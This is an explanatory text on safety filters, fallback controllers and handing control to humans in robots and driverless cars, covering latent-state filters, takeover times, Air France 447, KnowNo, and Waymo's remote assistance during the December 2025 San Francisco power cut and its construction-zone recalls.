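When a safe situation and an unsafe one share a latent state, a latent safety filter must either accept a dangerous action or refuse a harmless one. In their paper on conservatism, Mootz and colleagues measure how often this happens.

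Two recorded latent states almost never match exactly, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject an unsafe action only by rejecting everything in that cell. To reject every recorded unsafe action, it must therefore reject a share of the safe actions at least as large as the overlap. If 400 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, the filter must reject at least 40% of the safe actions.

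Mootz and colleagues tested three filter designs on a simulated ball that moves through a maze. A block stands in a random place and appears only in the camera images. Each filter checks every proposed push and brakes the ball if it rejects the push. The researchers set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| How the filter gets its latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
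|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| World model trained without safety labels | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The trained filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because they could make different decisions within a cell. With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter and had far fewer collisions.

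The ordinary world model had discarded information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter based on the ordinary world model distinguished the two scenes in none of the pairs, while the filter with the separate encoder distinguished them in 86%. The ordinary model's filter met its 2% target overall but accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, compared with 3% for the filter with the separate encoder. But the separate encoder learned which information to keep by training on labelled dangers, so it may discard the signs of a danger that nobody has labelled.

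*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that extra caution can't always make up for information that the encoder has discarded. Suppose the cart's latent state leaves out the battery's temperature. A cool battery stays cool, but a slightly warm one gets hotter without limit. If the latent states and actions are the same in both cases, no monitor that uses only these can detect the difference, and no finite safety margin is large enough. If a warm battery instead cools by itself, its temperature stays within limits and a finite margin can be enough.

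A filter can also perform poorly if it guards against too wide a range of outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, train a filter against the worst next state that might plausibly follow each action. In simulation, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another while friction and weight varied. Without a filter, 44% of runs succeeded and 54% failed. When the worst cases could include states unlike the training data, no run succeeded and 43% still failed. Excluding those states raised the success rate to 73% and reduced failures to 19%. On a physical arm that slid a fried egg onto a plate, the method cut failures from 44% to 13%. However, because the method excludes states unlike its training data, it can't prepare for outcomes of that kind.

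### A backup outside its own competence region

Whatever makes the policy fail may also make the backup fail. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) points out that a physical fault can change how a machine moves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. UNISafe's fallback policy learns in the same world model whose mistakes it is meant to guard against. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee requires the baseline controller and the decision module to run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can stop both.

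A backup only has to reach safety, so it can rely on fewer and more pessimistic assumptions. The vehicle's engineers could assume that its brakes always work half as well as on a dry road. The vehicle would then have to drive at 11.2 m/s instead of 15 m/s to keep its stopping distance at 27.75 m. The lower speed would protect it on the wet road even if no monitor detected the water, but perhaps not on ice. A backup also doesn't have to be trained in the same simulator as the policy. Rana and colleagues built their controller by hand, so there was no reason to expect it to share the policy's mistakes.

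Engineers can also monitor the backup controller. UNISafe has an optional rule that halts the robot and requests human help if the ensemble also disagrees strongly about the fallback action. In the Jenga task, the filter kept working when the target block changed colour, but it halted the robot when the images differed greatly from the training data. Halting is more suitable for a robot arm on a table than for an aeroplane in flight. Because the rule relies on the same ensemble, it would also miss a wet floor that looks dry.

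### When the fallback does harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw them into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 6 m at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

According to Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the software mistook the impact for a collision from the side, so it tried to move the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a collision.

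Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, since a car stopped in its lane blocks traffic and may cause another crash. Here, the choice of fallback depended on what the car had hit, and the software got that wrong.

A fallback can still be worthwhile if it sometimes does harm. Let $q$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $h_c$ the expected harm from carrying on when it is, and $h_f$ the expected harm from the fallback. If carrying on after a false alarm is harmless, the fallback is better when

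$$q\,h_c > h_f.$$

Suppose continuing to drive after a real alarm does 100 units of harm on average, and stopping in a motorway lane does 5. Stopping is then justified if more than 5% of alarms are real. In an empty car park, where stopping does almost no harm, it is justified even if very few alarms are real.

Engineers don't know $q$ for genuine novelty, and they can also be badly wrong about $h_f$, as the Cruise crash shows. They can reduce this risk by choosing a fallback whose harm depends as little as possible on the perception that may have failed. For example, a car that has stopped after an unexplained impact on a city street blocks a lane if it stays there, but it can't drag anyone trapped underneath.

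## Handing control to a human

A person can often make sense of a situation that the simulator never contained, so many systems send their alarms to one. There are three common arrangements:

- *Takeover:* a driver or pilot assumes control at once, while the machine is still moving.
- *Remote assistance:* the machine stops or waits, and a distant helper answers its question.
- *Review:* the machine shuts down, and an operator studies what happened before letting it run again.

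A takeover needs the earliest alarm. If a person needs $h$ seconds to understand the problem and respond, the alarm has to come at least $h$ seconds before the last moment at which their response can prevent harm. With remote assistance, the alarm has to leave time for a safe stop but not for the helper's answer. Aurora (2026), a company that runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that a truck's safety should not depend on a helper responding. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A review can take weeks, but it needs good records, and the alarm must already have stopped the machine in time.

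### How quickly people take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies of drivers taking control from automation. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels 82 m in 2.72 seconds and 594 m in 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Individual times also varied more where the average was longer, so engineers can't allow for slow drivers by adding a small fixed margin to the average.

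In Eriksson and Stanton's driving simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request.

A driver can have both hands on the wheel without being in control of the car. *Transition to Manual* (2014), by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off.

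People lose track of a process they aren't controlling. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with a simulated expert system, which then failed. Those who had worked with full automation decided more slowly afterwards than those who had worked by hand. They perceived the basic facts about as well but understood less of what the facts meant.

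Volunteers in an experiment usually know that a takeover is likely. A driver who has had no alarm for a year may do worse.

### Air France 447

Professional pilots can also fail to take over safely. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. According to the final report (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the speed readings then disagreed, which caused the autopilot and, soon after, the automatic thrust control to disconnect.

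One of the two co-pilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

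The autopilot's disconnection worked as a novelty detector because it responded at once to bad data. But it left the co-pilots to handle unreliable airspeed manually at high altitude, which, according to the BEA, they had not been trained to do. It also didn't show them which instruments they could still trust.

The stall warning then made matters worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. The warning's silence was misleading because it had left the range in which it was reliable.

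### When a robot should ask

A robot that can safely wait has more time to consult a person, but it still has to determine when to do so. KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applies conformal prediction to this decision. A language model proposes several possible next actions and gives each one a confidence $f(x,y)$, where $x$ is the situation and $y$ the action. Engineers then set a threshold:

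1. They collect $n$ situations for which they know the correct action $y_i$.
2. For each one they compute $1 - f(x_i, y_i)$, which is high when the model had little confidence in the correct action.
3. For a target success rate of $1-\varepsilon$, they calibrate a limit $\hat q$ on these numbers in the same way as an alarm threshold.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action in the set
$$C(x) = \{y : f(x,y) \ge 1 - \hat q\}.$$
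5. If the set holds exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

Suppose the target is 85% and calibration gives $\hat q = 0.7$. The robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.3. Suppose a person tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the table. It might give the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.40. It keeps both, so it asks which one the person means. If the confidences were 0.85 and 0.10, it would pick up the plastic bowl without asking.

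KnowNo's set of candidate actions includes the correct one at least 85% of the time, so a robot with a reliable helper succeeds at least that often. Ren and colleagues found that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with. But the 85% guarantee assumes that new situations are exchangeable with the calibration ones. In an unfamiliar situation, the language model may assign high confidence to one wrong action, so the set contains only that action and the robot doesn't ask for help.

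In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) studied how a robot that learns by imitating a person asks for help when that person starts to do the task differently. Their method, ConformalDAgger, adjusts its uncertainty estimate during operation by comparing its predicted actions with the person's, much as adaptive conformal inference adjusts a threshold. In simulation and on a physical robot arm, it requested more help after the change than a method based on ensemble disagreement, and so learned the new behaviour sooner. The ensemble's members are unlikely to disagree after such a change, because the scene looks the same as before.

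In this test, what the person wanted was new, but the robot's surroundings were not. ConformalDAgger also needs some feedback while the robot is confident, because otherwise misplaced confidence would go undetected. The theorems about asking a mentor have the same gap, because they assume that the agent can already recognise an unfamiliar situation.

### Remote helpers for robotaxis

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are the largest current test of remote assistance. Waymo had about 3,000 robotaxis in February 2026.

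Waymo tests and trains its driving software in simulation as well as on roads. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes a simulator, based on Google DeepMind's world model Genie 3, that generates camera images and laser-scanner data. Engineers can use it to generate scenes that cars rarely or never record, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road. This widens the range of situations the software has practised, but only to those somebody thinks to generate, and there is little real footage of such scenes to check the simulator against.

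When a Waymo car is uncertain on the road, it can request help from a human. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these helpers answer specific requests, and the driving software can accept or reject their advice. Helpers don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. About 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. The median one-way delay was about 0.15 seconds to helpers in the US and 0.25 seconds to those abroad. These delays exclude the time a car waits for a free helper.

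Human helpers can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven driverless vehicle companies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a helper and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. All seven companies had said that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

### The San Francisco power cut

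On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car requests confirmation from a human helper that it can proceed, and waits for the answer.

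Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that some traffic signals were dark by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and the human helpers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

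Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes from which, by the regulator's definition, they could not continue without outside help, but in over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops came from ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark signals. One car could also make several stops. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a later city hearing instead refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is hard to reconcile with 829 cars.

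SFCTA reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. Stopping is a safe fallback for one car but much less safe when hundreds of cars stop on the same streets during an emergency.

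Most of the stops at dark signals were probably needless, because the cars could usually cross. The rule that cars request confirmation was a precaution from Waymo's early deployment, and the company says it had worked in smaller power cuts.

### Why requests arrive together

Simple queueing arithmetic shows how a team of helpers can be large enough for years and then fail within an hour. The numbers here are invented because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help.

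Suppose a fleet has 800 cars. Each sends a help request about once an hour, at random and independently of the others, and a helper needs one minute on average to answer. About 13.3 requests then arrive per minute, which keeps 13.3 helpers busy on average. With 25 helpers, a standard queueing formula predicts that about 0.3% of requests will arrive when all of them are busy.

Now suppose that a power cut makes every car ask once per ten minutes of driving. The 800 cars send 80 requests a minute and the helpers can answer 25, so at first the queue grows by 55 cars a minute. It stops growing only because waiting cars don't send new requests. The balance comes when 250 cars are driving, since these send 25 requests a minute. The other 550 are standing still, 25 of them with a helper and 525 in the queue, and each new request waits

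$$\frac{525}{25} = 21 \text{ minutes.}$$

Even a small tendency to ask at the same time matters. If each of $N$ cars asks in a given minute with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two cars is $\rho$, the variance of the number of requests is

$$N p (1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big].$$

For this fleet, $p = 1/60$. The standard deviation is 3.6 requests if the cars are independent. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is 10.9, about three times as large. This gap widens in larger fleets because the term with $\rho$ grows with the number of cars. Independent requests even out in a large fleet, which lets a company employ fewer helpers per car. A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days will therefore be least prepared when its whole fleet meets something new at once.

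Hiring enough people for the surge would be expensive, because the fleet would need at least 73 helpers to keep up during the power cut and about 60 of them would be idle on a normal day. The alternative is to give one answer that applies to all the cars. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News, 2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

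This should prevent the same failure from happening again. But both changes are specific to dark signals, and the next event that affects a whole fleet may be something else. An alert on the total number of requests, whatever their subject, would cover more cases. Sharing an answer also spreads mistakes, because a helper who wrongly says to proceed then endangers every car in the region instead of one.

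### Cars that drove on

In other incidents in 2026, Waymo's cars took too few precautions. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers freeway construction zones. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered active construction.

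According to the report, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, the car may have detected the cones and still driven between them. The report doesn't break down the 13 entries by cause.

Waymo again restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also enabled helpers to do more for a car that had entered a zone.

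The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November, but three days later three more cars entered coned-off lanes. Around the same time, a car tried to pass police weaving across a freeway to slow traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the size of the resulting recall as 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

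A separate recall concerned junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer. In this case the car recognised the unusual situation at first but apparently then lost track of it. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November.

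An agent can detect a hazard but respond too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, slowed down but didn't stop when they detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross.

| Situation | Did the car recognise it? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic signals | Usually | Some cars waited for a helper although they could probably have crossed |
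| Flooded lane | Yes, as a possible hazard | The car slowed but might not stop |
| Junction directed by an officer | At first | A collision after something obstructed the officer |
| Freeway construction zone | No, or it ranked other hazards higher | The car drove in at speed |

More helpers would have shortened the queue at the dark signals, but they would do little for a car that drives into a construction zone without asking for help. Helpers don't watch the cars continuously, so a car that raises no alarm usually has no human backup. A rule that makes cars ask less often can reduce needless requests, but it also removes some chances for a person to notice a hazard the car didn't recognise.

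Engineers who work on driverless cars know about construction zones, but the software mishandled particular layouts of signs, cones and traffic, and the failures recurred after an update meant to fix them. They also came in groups, with five cars in one day, then seven, then three. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so flagging the first car's entry could have warned the rest.

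Human review finally stopped the cars. After cars entered closed lanes in April and May, Waymo's safety committee met within a day and restricted freeway driving while engineers looked for the causes. California's regulator did the same in November. When Waymo filed the recall, it was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.
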